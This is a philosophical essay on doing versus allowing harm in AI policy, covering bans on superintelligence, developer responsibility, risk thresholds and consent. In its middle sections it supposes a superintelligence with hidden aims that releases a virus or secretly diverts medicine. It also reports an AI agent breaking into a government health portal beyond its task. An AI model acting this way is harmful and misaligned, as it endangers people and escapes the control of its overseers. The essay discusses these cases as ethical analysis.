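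Two commenters in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper argued about whether laws of this kind harm patients. One favored faster AI and was probably Barnett, since the comments repeat his essay's complaint about letting 10^23 possible future people outweigh everyone now alive. This commenter said that anyone who stops a cancer cure from being developed in time has harmed the patient who dies, no matter what the act is called.

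An opponent replied that people sue a factory whose carcinogen gave them cancer, but nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before she would have discovered a cure, or an agency for turning down her grant. The opponent thought only the factory had harmed patients.

The defender of faster AI then asked about someone who stops a life-saving operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head. On this view, a government that uses force to block medical progress is like the gunman, while the retiring scientist merely declines to contribute.

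The opponent accepted that the gunman harms the patient but denied that the use of force is the reason. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation also harms the patient, without forcing anyone. Someone who forces a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but not the people the scientist might have cured.

Whether someone can be sued is a poor guide to whether they did harm or allowed it, because a possible lawsuit shows only that they owed a duty. The surgeon who walks out mid-operation provided the aid, and it requires further work from the surgeon, so on McMahan's tests this is letting the patient die. The family can still sue, because the surgeon took on a duty to finish. Courts also hear cases about omissions by parents and doctors. The defender of faster AI made a similar reply, conceding that nobody could sue the policymakers but promising to fight the regulations anyway.

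The opponent later put the point better, saying that death is a harm to the person who dies, but the disease is responsible for it. Saying that regulation "would cause grave harm" puts an extra burden on its supporters, because people expect a stronger justification for a harmful policy than for one that fails to prevent harm. Saying that regulation costs lives would avoid this, and the opponent noticed that Bostrom uses the word "cost".

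That complaint about the language is fair, but it does not show that the burden is undeserved, because a ban stops others from preventing harm rather than merely failing to prevent it.

The surgeon and the scientist also differ in how close the rescue is, which neither side mentioned. Suppose soldiers stop the scientist at the door of a hospital, carrying the finished cure. The patients inside have as good a complaint as the patient on the operating table. Now suppose the gunman threatens a medical student, who drops out and would otherwise have saved somebody's life 12 years later. The gunman has wronged the student, but it is much less clear that he has wronged the future patient. The force is the same in all of these cases, but they differ in whether there is already a rescue to stop and whether anyone can say whom it would have saved.

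A law against training a superintelligence is closer to threatening the student, while a law against releasing a system that had passed every test would be closer to the gunman in the operating room. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would mostly resemble the threat to the student, because it would stop development before anyone has a cure to deliver. If the headline in Reason is right that the Act would also reach today's AI, it would partly resemble the gunman's act too, and its supporters would need to say what should happen to people who already depend on those systems.

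### Who has a claim to the cure?

The opponent in the LessWrong discussion argued that people have no legal or moral right to what scientists produce, unless public money has already paid for the work. This is a good reply to patients who complain that a laboratory never built anything, because they can't insist that particular researchers spend their lives on a cure. If taxes had paid for the system, the patients would have a better case.

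But patients can object to a ban without claiming any right to the cure. In a variant of the cancelled donation story, you want the money to go to the village, but a neighbor stops it by imitating your voice on the phone. The villagers had no right to your income, but they can still complain about the neighbor, who had no authority to decide whether they should get it. Similarly, a person may have no right to a company's help and still have a claim that others should not block help the company is willing to give.

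The neighbor interferes with money that belongs to someone else, and a government that bans a company's system interferes with the company's machines and the work of its staff. On Hanser's view, this interference makes the ban worse than merely allowing the deaths. Hall, however, thinks that the rules about denying people resources do not rest on rights people have before political institutions exist. A legislature might then say that it was settling what the company is entitled to do with its machines, not taking away something the company already had.

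Owning the means of rescue can't always justify withdrawing it. If a city council passed a law taking ownership of every firefighter's net, it could not then justify removing one from under a falling person by saying that the net was its own. Changing who owns the means of rescue doesn't change what happens to the people who need it. A government therefore needs a reason for withholding superintelligence that the patients themselves could take seriously.

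Danger to other people can justify blocking a rescue, even when the person who blocks it doesn't own what the rescue requires. Owning a truck full of medicine does not entitle the driver to run over somebody lying in the road, and police who block the road do not wrong the patients waiting for the medicine, even though the truck and the medicine belong to someone else. In Philippa Foot's example, a hospital may not make a gas that would save five patients if doing so would poison a sixth. If so, somebody who shuts off the gas supply prevents a rescue that nobody was entitled to carry out.

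The defender of faster AI conceded part of this, admitting that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. Barnett writes in his essay that he would accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in those ten years.

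His figure of a billion deaths in a decade is too high, since about 620 million people would die in that time at Bostrom's rate of 170,000 a day. His examples still hold with the corrected figure. With eight billion people alive, ten percentage points of extinction risk amount to 800 million expected deaths, compared with at most 62 million from the year's delay. One percentage point amounts to 80 million expected deaths, far fewer than the deaths from a ten-year delay if superintelligence could have saved most of the 620 million.

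Barnett favors a presumption of liberty and dislikes coercion, but he also weighs consequences, and would accept a delay if it made people enough safer. So the comparison with the gunman can't settle whether a ban is wrong unless we first know what the surgeon was about to do.

A better comparison might be a surgeon who plans to operate on everyone in town without asking. The surgeon's reason is that most of them will otherwise die of something the operation could cure, but the surgeon also knows that it might kill them all. Many of the townspeople would want the operation, and others would be horrified. Olle Haggstrom's view in *Full speed ahead* is like that of the horrified townspeople. He is 58, thinks the race to superintelligence may kill him before he reaches 65, and finds the case for accelerating it abhorrent in present circumstances. Stopping the surgeon would deprive some people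 of a cure they would have chosen, but it would also protect people like Haggstrom from a danger they did not accept.

This justification lasts only as long as the danger does. If tests showed that a system was safe and the ban stayed in force, the government would be like someone blocking the road when nobody is lying in it. Bostrom warns that a single dominant actor, or an international body with broad discretion, might keep postponing the launch as each date approached. A ban is therefore easier to defend if it specifies what evidence would be enough to lift it.

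### Is it murder?

Andreessen's charge of "a form of murder" needs both a killing and the lack of a good enough justification.

The claim that withholding superintelligence is killing fails for a company that never builds one, and for a company that holds back a finished system while testing it. None of the philosophers who disagree about the net and respirator cases would call either of these a killing.

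Andreessen could reply that letting people die is as bad as killing them. Rachels defends that claim about famine in *Killing and Starving to Death*, while granting that people who spend money on trivial things instead of famine relief "do not feel like murderers". But if slowing AI is a form of murder for that reason, so is nearly every other use of time or money that could have saved a life, including most investments in software. The claim would also remove any special objection to slowing AI to prevent a larger number of deaths, so anyone who holds it has to compare the deaths on both sides and can't condemn "any deceleration" in advance.

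A ban gives Andreessen a better case, because on Quinn's and Bennett's accounts those who impose it act rather than merely refrain from acting. McMahan's tests also support him if the system is already finished. Rickless would still call the ban allowing harm, and Hanser would call it preventing people from being saved. But if officials knew that a system was safe and would cure thousands of people that month, and forbade its release to protect a rival's profits, it would be understandable to call this murder, whether or not it was strictly killing.

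But Andreessen's phrase also covers a blocked AI that nobody has built yet. In that case, the patients are like those the medical student might have saved years later, and the officials believe, with some reason, that the system could kill a great many people. If the officials turn out to be wrong, they will have made a terrible mistake, and people will have died who could have been saved. They could be seriously blamed for that without being accused of murder.

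Supporters of caution can also accept this charge. A post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence discusses the objection that a moratorium on AI would leave people to die whom more advanced technology might have saved. Its author still thinks powerful AI should ideally be developed a lot more slowly, but says the objection is important and deserves a full airing.

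## Is empowering a superintelligence that turns harmful a case of doing harm?

Suppose a company gives a superintelligence control of several automated laboratories so that it can develop vaccines. The system has aims of its own that are easier to pursue without people in the way, so it makes a deadly virus and releases it. The company contributed nothing after granting access to the laboratories, and the system made every later choice that led to the deaths. This makes the case harder to classify than pushing someone into a river.

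### Three ways to describe a launch

On one description, the company started the sequence of events that killed people, because nobody was in danger from this virus until the system gained control of the laboratories. Rickless likewise says that an executioner who opens the trap door of a gallows starts the sequence that kills the prisoner.

But the system may have been hostile for months, held back only by the locks on its network. If so, the company removed a barrier, which Foot counts as allowing harm. McMahan's tests seem to give the same answer, because the company provided the locks and had to keep maintaining them. Opening them would be like a doctor unplugging the hospital's own respirator.

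That can't be right, because it would equally excuse a zoo that opened its tiger's cage during visiting hours. McMahan's tests work for fires, famines and diseases that the person withdrawing the aid did not create, but they don't take into account where the danger came from, as Foot's distinction does. In a passage that *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* quotes, she contrasts sequences that we originate with sequences that we allow to continue, which "did not start by our agency". A company that trains and releases a dangerous system can't meet that condition, though an official who lifts a restriction on somebody else's system might.

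The company could object that the system formed its plan only after the launch, so there was no harmful sequence for the company to originate. One of Quinn's examples suggests that the order of events doesn't matter. A helpful man usually refuels his elderly neighbor's furnace before it runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbor dies. He has allowed the death, although the neighbor was in no danger before he left. Woollard concludes that the distinction depends on whether the harmful sequence is "appropriately independent" of the agent's behavior. She admits that this phrase needs more explanation, but it's clear enough how it applies here. The helpful man did not make the weather cold, whereas the company gave the superintelligence its training, abilities and access to the laboratories.

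On a third description, a launch merely lets events proceed. Bostrom hinted at this when a reader compared his proposal to a lottery that kills part of humanity. He replied that there may be reasons to regard such a lottery differently from "allowing technological progress to continue", though his calculation doesn't depend on this. The description is fair for voters, or for a government that isn't involved in the work, but not for a company that launches a system, because the company's own work is the progress in question.

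Both camps tend to describe their own option as merely allowing harm. People who favor an early launch talk about letting progress continue, and Andreessen calls the alternative murder. People who favor waiting say that patients who die during the wait are killed by their diseases, while laboratories gamble with everyone's lives.

The two camps disagree partly because they have different agents in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm thinks the right baseline is usually what would happen if the agent did not intervene. (She makes an exception for harms with more than one sufficient cause, as when a rival was about to launch anyway.) If the company did nothing, its system would stay locked up and nobody would die of the virus, so launching is an intervention. If the government did nothing, the company would launch, so a ban is also an intervention. A company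 that holds back and a government that stands aside can therefore both say that they only allowed what followed. A company that launches or a government that bans can't say this just because it wants the other side to bear the burden of justification.

### The passenger on the train

Quinn argues that a machine's behavior can sometimes count as something its user does, even if the user sits still. In a case that Woollard discusses in *The New Trolley Problem*, a train is carrying you to rescue five people when you see a man trapped on the track ahead. You could pull the cord to stop the train, but freeing the man would take too long for you to save the five. Quinn thinks that you violate the constraint against doing harm if you let the train run on, because it is under your control and you want it to keep moving for the sake of the five. He calls this "a kind of complicity".

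Your reason for not stopping the train matters a great deal to Quinn. If you don't pull the cord because you are holding a bandage on a bleeding passenger, and you would be glad if someone else pulled it, Quinn would not call this killing, since the train no longer serves your purpose when it runs over the man.

A train is an agent in the sense that a lawyer or a broker is, because it acts for someone. An AI system that carries out a company's instructions fits this description better than a train, since it works out for itself how to achieve what the company wants. But a representative can also stop acting for the client, so a client whose lawyer robs a bank while working on the case has not robbed the bank.

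So the answer depends on how the superintelligence turns harmful. Suppose a hospital network lets it allocate drugs, and it secretly takes medicine from patients in one town because this saves more lives elsewhere. If the directors find out and leave it running because they want more lives saved overall, they are in the position of Quinn's passenger. The company's directors in the virus case would stop the machine at once if they could, so by Quinn's test they are not killing through it when they fail to stop it.

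This doesn't clear them, because the train case is about people who do nothing. On Quinn's general account, people do harm if their most direct contribution to it is an action, and the company acted when it gave the system control of the laboratories. The train case is needed only to argue that people who never approved the launch, but later let the system carry on for their own benefit, also count as doing harm.

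Woollard accepts that people can do harm through objects without moving, but she doubts that control and intention explain it. Suppose a log is rolling toward your enemy. You could block it with a stone, but you leave it alone because you want your enemy to get hurt. You have control and a bad intention, yet you only allow the harm. Quinn could reply that the log was never acting for you, while the train was taking you where you wanted to go. That seems a good reply, although it uses "acting for someone" to explain much of what he had explained by control and intention.

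Her other case is harder for Quinn. Your car skids toward a pedestrian, and you fail to swerve because you are distracted or too frightened. You don't intend the car to hit anyone, but you still do harm. Woollard explains this by saying that we treat the car as part of the driver, and *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* describes the car in such cases as an extension of the driver's body.

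If she is right, the fact that developers never wanted a catastrophe doesn't show that they merely allowed it. But a superintelligence is hard to count as an extension of anyone's body, because people would want one largely for its ability to do things that they could not plan or even follow. It is too independent to be like a car with a driver, and in the virus case it has stopped serving the company, so it is not like Quinn's train either.

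### Can a machine do harm?

Rain and lightning can hurt people without violating anyone's rights. Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, whose work Woollard discusses, consider autonomous machines more like natural disasters than human agents. They argue that acting for a reason requires beliefs or desires, which require consciousness, and that machines aren't conscious, at least for now. On this view, a virus released by a machine would resemble a natural epidemic, except that somebody built the machine.

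They nevertheless find it hard to see how designing and deploying a machine that will kill a particular person is less wrong than killing that person directly. Woollard points out that their examples involve people who program a machine to violate rights, and that it isn't clear what they would think about people who fail to program it not to. The second case matters for superintelligence because a catastrophic launch would probably result from a failure to give the system the right aims. But a company that sells a car before getting the brakes to work hasn't designed it to kill anyone either, and it would be strange to say that the company merely failed to rescue the pedestrians the car hits.

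Other philosophers are more willing to call machines agents. Christian List compares them to corporations, which can hold something like beliefs and act on them even though they have no conscious experience. He thinks engineers could design machines that make moral judgments and bear responsibility. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders set a much less demanding standard, counting a program as a moral agent if its actions have results that we care about. They call such programs accountable but not morally responsible. Woollard thinks the constraint against doing harm would apply straightforwardly to machines of the kind List has in mind, but that meeting Floridi and Sanders's standard doesn't settle whether it applies to a machine.

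Even if the superintelligence were a full moral agent, its guilt wouldn't remove the company's. An employer who gives a violent guard a gun and the keys to a nursery is seriously to blame if the guard shoots someone.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm argues in a 2020 essay that machines can violate a victim's moral status just as people can. Defenses of the constraint against doing harm that appeal to the victim's status therefore apply to machines as well as people. Quinn's argument that people must have a say over their own bodies is one such defense. Defenses that appeal to the agent's own point of view may not apply to a machine without experiences. This makes Scheffler's argument about regulating our own conduct harder to apply to the machine, though it still applies to the people who launch it.

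Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance as early as 1996. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) describes the case as one in which somebody must program the ambulance in advance either always to get dying patients to the hospital as fast as possible, even if it hits pedestrians, or never to do so. In Woollard's version, a driverless car carrying a dying passenger down a very narrow road comes to a pedestrian trapped in the way. It can't swerve, and the passenger will die if it stops. Woollard thinks it must stop, just as a human driver would have to, and concludes that the constraint against doing harm has to cover machines in some form.

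The same case counts against programming a superintelligence to harm people whenever this would speed up a cure. It is less relevant to a company that tries to program in a constraint against such harm and fails.

### Conventions that nobody has settled

Woollard thinks it isn't yet settled who does harm when a driverless car kills someone. With ordinary cars, drivers count as doing what their cars do, and she thinks this may rest partly on a convention so familiar that we no longer notice it. No one stands in quite the same relation to a driverless car. We might decide to treat an owner, a user or a manufacturer as doing what the car does, or to treat the car itself as an agent, even if strictly speaking it isn't one. Once such a practice is in place, she thinks, the constraint against doing harm really does apply.

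She thinks the answer depends on how we understand these machines' behavior, which kinds of machines people develop, and what society expects of makers and owners before it allows the machines on the road. Existing ideas about action rule out some answers but don't always leave just one.

Woollard rejects the option of deciding that the constraint against doing harm doesn't apply to machines. She leaves open who does the harm, or whom we should treat as doing it. A developer might say that no convention yet makes a launch a case of doing harm, but on her view this wouldn't mean that the victims had no protection.

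People can adjust the rules for driverless cars after each crash, but a bad enough launch of a superintelligence might leave nobody to adjust the rules for it. So if these conventions matter, people need to agree on them before the launch, and the companies that hope to benefit shouldn't be the only ones who choose them.

Responsibility for creating a danger may be one good reason to choose one convention over another. Nyholm reports that Kamm and Antti Kauppinen both object to treating everyone in a car crash like the equally innocent people in a trolley case. Kauppinen thinks that users of driverless cars create a risk and that the cars should shift danger from outsiders to those users. Woollard suspects that the connection may be less direct, and that we may count users as doing harm partly because we already hold them responsible for the risk. If that is right, a company that decides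 to empower a superintelligence is much more plausibly counted as doing harm than a patient who later takes one of the superintelligence's drugs.

Woollard also asks whether a machine may allow harm. In a case from Geoff Keeling, a motorcyclist is skidding toward a crowd, and a driverless car could save the crowd only by driving into the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks requiring this would be too demanding. Woollard sets aside whether killing the motorcyclist is permissible and asks who would bear the burden of requiring it if it is. An empty car does not own its body as a person does. Its programmers have to give it some response to such situations anyway, and programming it to intervene need not be more demanding for them than programming it to brake.

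A superintelligence would therefore have no claim of its own to be left alone while patients died, unless it had interests that mattered for their own sake. Its owner could still object to giving up the computers, but Woollard thinks permissions to withhold property are much weaker than permissions to withhold one's body, and depend more on convention.

The case is different if the self-driving car has passengers. If it drives into the path of a crash to save others, nobody asks the passengers to do anything, but the car moves them into danger, so their complaint is about something done to them. People in a society run by a superintelligence would be in much the same position. If it took risks with the food supply to find cures sooner, they could object that it was endangering them, and the patients' need for help would not answer that objection.

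### The responsibility gap

If the machine is not a moral agent and the people who launched it could not control it, perhaps nobody is responsible for what it does. Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about learning machines. He argued that we can fairly hold a manufacturer or operator responsible only if they knew enough about the machine's behavior and had enough control over it. A machine that keeps learning changes its behavior in ways that neither can predict. Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

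According to Woollard, Nyholm replies that designers can and should avoid the gap. If people can adjust a machine's settings and switch it off, the machine works as a subordinate under their supervision. We can then hold the supervisors responsible, as we do in human hierarchies. Elena Popa adds that machines rely on human goals and values, so people are involved in what machines do. Woollard notes that Nyholm's solution depends on whether engineers design all such machines this way.

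That condition is a serious one for superintelligence, because a system that people could still correct and switch off would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe. Nyholm's solution is therefore least secure where a catastrophe is most likely. Popa's point is also less reassuring if nobody meant to give the system its goals.

The responsibility gap is narrower than it looks, however. The developers may have had no way of knowing that the system would make a virus, but they could have known that they were unable to predict what it would do. They also controlled whether to give it the laboratories, so they can't excuse themselves by saying that they later had no control over it. Matthias's argument has more force when developers have tested a system thoroughly and have good reason to think that they understand it.

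Even if there is a responsibility gap and nobody is to blame for a catastrophe, it doesn't follow that the company only allowed the harm. A careful driver who fatally hits a child through no fault of their own has still killed the child.

### When someone else's choice comes in between

*Causation in the Law*, by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, sets out the traditional legal principle that if one person creates an opportunity for harm and another takes it, the second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the chain of causation. In the English case *R v Kennedy* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the supplier's manslaughter conviction because the dead man had freely chosen to take the drug. Unlike him, the victims of a superintelligence would not have chosen the act that harmed them.

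Foreseeability counts for more in the law of negligence. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders on a supervised trip escaped and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owners a duty of care, even though the boys had acted by choice. Under a similar American rule, if someone's conduct is careless because a third party might misbehave, that misbehavior doesn't free the careless person from liability.

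This rule applies well to a superintelligence. The main reason to worry about empowering one is that it might choose to do something terrible, so its developer could hardly treat that choice as an unforeseeable interruption. But the rule only removes the excuse that somebody or something else made the final choice. It doesn't show that the developer did the harm rather than allowed it. The yacht's owners, for example, complained that the officers in charge had failed to supervise the boys, which looks like allowing harm.

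In practice, people have usually expected companies to answer for the harm. Nyholm describes three crashes involving self-driving cars. Google admitted partial responsibility when one of its cars hit a bus in 2016. Tesla denied all responsibility for a driver's death that year, and Uber offered a settlement to the family of a pedestrian killed by one of its cars in 2018. Many commentators thought Tesla and Uber should have faced heavier consequences.

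An OpenAI agent working on a health research task broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent opened public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI, and Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports that a main complaint was the company's delay in disclosing the breach. That complaint concerns the company's own conduct, so it leaves open whether OpenAI counts as having done what its agent did.

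Legislators are trying to settle the liability question more directly. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Under such a law, a victim would not have to show that the developer wanted the machine to continue, as Quinn's account requires. According to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability, but Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) describes renewed calls for one, including debate about harm during testing, after recent incidents with AI agents. Laws like these could help create the conventions that Woollard says are missing.

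### Failing to recall a system after launch

Six months after the launch, a company might discover that its system is dangerous, while it can still shut the system down. It is hard to say whether a failure to shut it down would be a new case of allowing harm or part of the harm the company did by launching.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example that philosophers use to discuss this problem. In the morning, someone puts a lethal dose of poison in a teapot from which one person drinks every afternoon. The poisoner can still warn the victim. Jason Hanna argues that keeping quiet would be a failure to stop the morning's act from becoming a killing, not a second killing.

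Hanna compares this failure with ordinary cases of doing and allowing harm. If the poisoner can either warn the one victim or save five strangers from drowning, it seems that the poisoner must warn the victim. Normally we should save the five, so letting your own poison take effect is worse than merely allowing a death. But suppose five people are about to drink the tea, and the poisoner can reach them only by driving over an unconscious person on a mountain path. Driving over that person seems wrong, even though it would leave the poisoner with one victim instead of five. So failing to warn people isn't as bad as killing them now.

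A developer is more like a cook who learns at noon that the breakfast mushrooms may have been toxic than like a poisoner. The cook meant no harm but still has a special duty to warn the guests. Similarly, a company that learns of a dangerous flaw should assign its engineers to recalling the system before a separate project, even if that project might save more people. But having created the danger doesn't entitle the company to bomb a data center with staff inside. If the system threatened everyone alive, the number of lives at stake might justify the bombing, but that justification wouldn't depend on who created the danger.

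Ingmar Persson doubts that anyone can justify this middle position. You have to care especially about your own wrongs to explain why you should warn your own victim first, and he thinks this has an air of "repulsive moral self-indulgence". You also have to give special importance to what you are doing now to explain why you may not run someone over to undo those wrongs, and he finds this mysterious. He imagines a person who feels a spasm coming in a finger that rests on a trigger, where the gun will kill someone if she lets the spasm happen. Persson can't see why it should matter morally that the twitch comes from inside her body instead of outside it.

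The charge of self-indulgence is less convincing when the agent is a company. The guests' complaint is that the cook served them the mushrooms, and it doesn't depend on how the cook feels. People endangered by a launch have a similar claim on the company that launched the system, which strangers who need some other kind of help don't have. They should keep this claim even if the company's management changes, since the new directors take over control of the system along with the profits.

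Charlotte Unruh thinks cases like the teapot are more common than they look. They belong to a larger group in which someone contributes to a harm in more than one way. Her example is deciding whether to limit the damage from our own past carbon emissions. A launched superintelligence would be another example, because its developer would contribute through the launch, each update, and every day it left the system running.

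This also gives developers a reason to keep the ability to shut a system down for as long as they are unsure about it. The cook who makes a mistake at breakfast can still get help to the guests before the poison acts. A company that empowers a system it can't switch off will have no such chance, and it can't excuse itself later by saying it could no longer do anything.

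## Does the distinction hold when harm is only risked?

A developer who empowers a superintelligence doesn't know whether it will kill anyone, whereas in the standard examples of doing harm the outcome is certain, as when you push Bob into the river and he drowns. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, thinks this focus on certain harm has left defenders of the constraint against doing harm without a clear account of what it requires of people who must act before they know the results.

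Nearly anything we do could kill somebody. A careful driver might hit a child, and a gas oven might explode. If the constraint against killing forbade every risk of killing, nobody could drive or cook. If it forbade only acts that were certain to kill, it would permit drunk driving, as well as any launch of superintelligence that had even a small chance of going well.

### Setting a threshold

One compromise applies the constraint only when the probability of killing someone is high enough, so it rules out reckless driving but not careful driving. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, object that a threshold gives odd results when we combine risks.

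In their example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save them only by shooting the skier. You don't know whether the skier means to kill them. Suppose you may shoot a would-be murderer but never an innocent person. Suppose also that, when you are unsure, you may shoot if the chance of innocence is below 10%. You put it at 8%, so you may shoot. If another skier with the same 8% chance of innocence is about to cause an avalanche on a different slope, you may shoot that one too. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is about 15%, so you may not shoot both.

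Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that constraints protect individual people, and that a pair of people has no rights beyond those of its members. Each skier has a complaint based on an 8% chance of being innocent. Nobody has an additional complaint based on the 15% chance that at least one of them is innocent, so you may shoot both.

This is a good answer about the skiers, but it doesn't solve a similar problem about superintelligence. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and a company plans to release ten versions of its system, each with a 2% chance of killing everyone. Every release falls below the threshold, but the chance that one of the ten kills everyone is about 18%. Each person faces the full 18% risk, so a theory that protects individuals has to count the releases together. If ten companies release one version each, everyone is in just as much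 danger, but no company has crossed the threshold.

A probability threshold also leaves out how many people could die. In a case from *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019), you are about to press a button that will bring you a modest benefit but might kill one person, with a probability just below the threshold. Then you learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people. You should clearly think again, although the probability hasn't changed. Assessing the risk to each person separately doesn't help, because none of the million is in more danger than the one person was.

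Unruh adds that people can act wrongly by increasing a risk that is already high. If a pedestrian is at risk on a slippery road, a driver shouldn't speed up, even if the risk was above the threshold before the driver arrived. Similarly, a company can't excuse a dangerous launch by pointing out that its rivals have already put everyone at risk.

### Letting the odds affect the strength of the constraint

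Thresholds appeal mainly to people who think that killing an innocent person is always wrong. Many contemporary defenders of the constraint are more moderate, and think you may not kill one person to save five but might be allowed to kill one to save a million. They can say that the reason against an act weakens as the chance of harm falls, without needing a point at which it disappears.

Kagan suggests that the less likely an act is to kill someone, the less good it has to do to be permissible. Douglas Portmore objects that this ignores the number of people at risk, as in the case of the button. Unruh avoids the objection by describing how strong our reasons are instead of saying directly which acts are permissible. In her view, any given chance of doing harm is harder to justify than an equal chance of merely allowing the same harm. But it might be permissible to push a boulder that had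 a 0.1% chance of crushing someone if doing so was certain to save a life.

This doesn't tell us how to compare a small chance of doing harm with a large chance of allowing it, as people have to do with superintelligence. Seth Lazar's approach, which MacAskill and Mogensen adopt, is more definite. We rank the possible outcomes by how strong the moral reasons for them are, counting an outcome as worse if the agent kills someone than if the agent lets someone die. Then we take an average, weighted by probability. Suppose a death you cause counts as much as ten deaths you allow. On this method, you may impose a 5% risk of death on one person to be sure of saving another, because 5% of ten deaths is half a death, but you may not impose a 20% risk, which counts as two deaths. Unruh notes that Sergio Tenenbaum argues against multiplying moral values by probabilities at all.

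If the constraint can weaken in this way, a small enough risk of catastrophe might be acceptable for the sake of very likely cures. But a small probability is less reassuring when everyone is in danger, because even a 1% risk means 80 million expected deaths, and the constraint gives those deaths extra weight.

Unruh uses Woollard's idea of imposition to explain why we may drive and cook despite the risk to others. If we had to avoid every trivial risk, we could hardly use our own bodies and belongings. So we may impose a risk if it is small and a rule against it would seriously interfere with our lives. This permission doesn't cover someone who enjoys dropping stones from a balcony onto the pavement, because giving up the hobby is no great sacrifice. It also doesn't cover launching a superintelligence, unless the danger is tiny, because a company barred from launching one could still do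 other work.

### Bostrom's surgery analogy

Critics of AI development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like a heart patient's decision about a risky bypass operation. Without the operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a small but growing risk of dying each day. The operation makes immediate death much more likely, but could add many years of better health. Bostrom argues that refusing the risk of superintelligence doesn't make people safe, since they will die of something else.

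He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, a launch raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. Bostrom's general version also allows for changes in the quality of life. A launch then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when:

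x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life afterward were twice as good, the limit on the launch's risk would rise from about 97% to almost 99%. The limit depends much more on how long people would live. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

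The inequality compares averages, so a launch can satisfy it and still be a very bad bet. At a risk of 96%, a launch would give people 56 expected years instead of 40, but they would almost certainly die that day. Someone could prefer an ordinary life without having miscalculated. Bostrom says the calculation shows only that a launch raises life expectancy under these assumptions, not that such a risk is acceptable. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting for a safer system, which he adds in later models.

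### Who agreed to the operation?

Bostrom writes that whether a patient should have surgery depends on things like her tolerance for risk, how much she cares about later years, and whether a better surgeon may become available. Two patients with the same heart disease could reasonably make different choices. One might refuse because she wants to be at her daughter's wedding next month. A surgeon who operated on her anyway would wrong her, even if the odds were good and she survived.

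If one patient wants an operation and another refuses it, a hospital can respect both choices by operating only on the first. But nobody could refuse superintelligence without stopping it for everyone else, as if a surgeon had to operate on a whole town or on no one.

Haggstrom complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a complete ban, which he thinks may be too much to ask. But he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent first.

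A majority vote is not the same as a patient's consent. If most patients on a ward voted for surgery, the surgeon still couldn't operate on the others. Haggstrom's standard is closer to the one we use for public decisions nobody can opt out of, such as whether to build a nuclear power station. It is still much better than letting a company decide, and it would give the people in danger some say in what happens to them.

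Supporters of an early launch could answer that nobody has asked dying patients whether they consent to waiting. But ordinary medical ethics already treats doing and allowing differently, since a surgeon needs permission to operate but not to refrain. This comparison is a better defense of a company that doesn't launch than of a government that stops others from launching.

Haggstrom also doubts that people want what Bostrom's models assume they want. He imagines asking the average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He expects bewilderment that anyone would ask, rather than an answer of 95%, 20% or even 1%. He considers it paternalism to say that people are confused and would want the launch if they thought clearly, and he rejects such paternalism when pursuing longer lives carries a 95% chance that everybody dies.

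This is a guess about public opinion, and a startled reaction to a strange question is neither informed refusal nor informed consent. People who learned more about the choice might accept some risk. That possibility is a reason to inform them and ask, but it doesn't entitle a developer to assume their answer.

Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today, while Haggstrom also cares about future generations. Bostrom states this limit openly and leaves future people for later work. Haggstrom objects that Bostrom can use the limit to disown the reckless policies his calculations seem to support. The limit also matters for consent, because a parent who would accept a 20% risk of death for a longer life might refuse the same gamble if it could also mean having no grandchildren.

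### When the old gain and the young lose

Even people who care only about their own life expectancy could disagree about a launch. Suppose success would give everyone 20 extra years. Someone with L years left would then have L + 20 years if the launch succeeded and none if it failed. If x is the probability of failure, the launch raises that person's life expectancy when (1 − x) × (L + 20) > L, or equivalently when x < 20/(L + 20).

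| Years left without a launch | Highest risk worth taking | Expected years if the risk is 40% | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25% | 48 | Loses 12 |
| 40 | 33% | 36 | Loses 4 |
| 30 | 40% | 30 | Neither |
| 10 | 67% | 18 | Gains 8 |

At a 40% risk, a launch would help people with less than 30 years left to live and hurt people with more. A grandparent could sensibly ask for the launch, but couldn't consent on behalf of a grandchild who had every reason to refuse and might be too young to be consulted. If the constraint against doing harm has any force, developers would need a stronger justification for taking 12 expected years from the young than for failing to give eight to the old.

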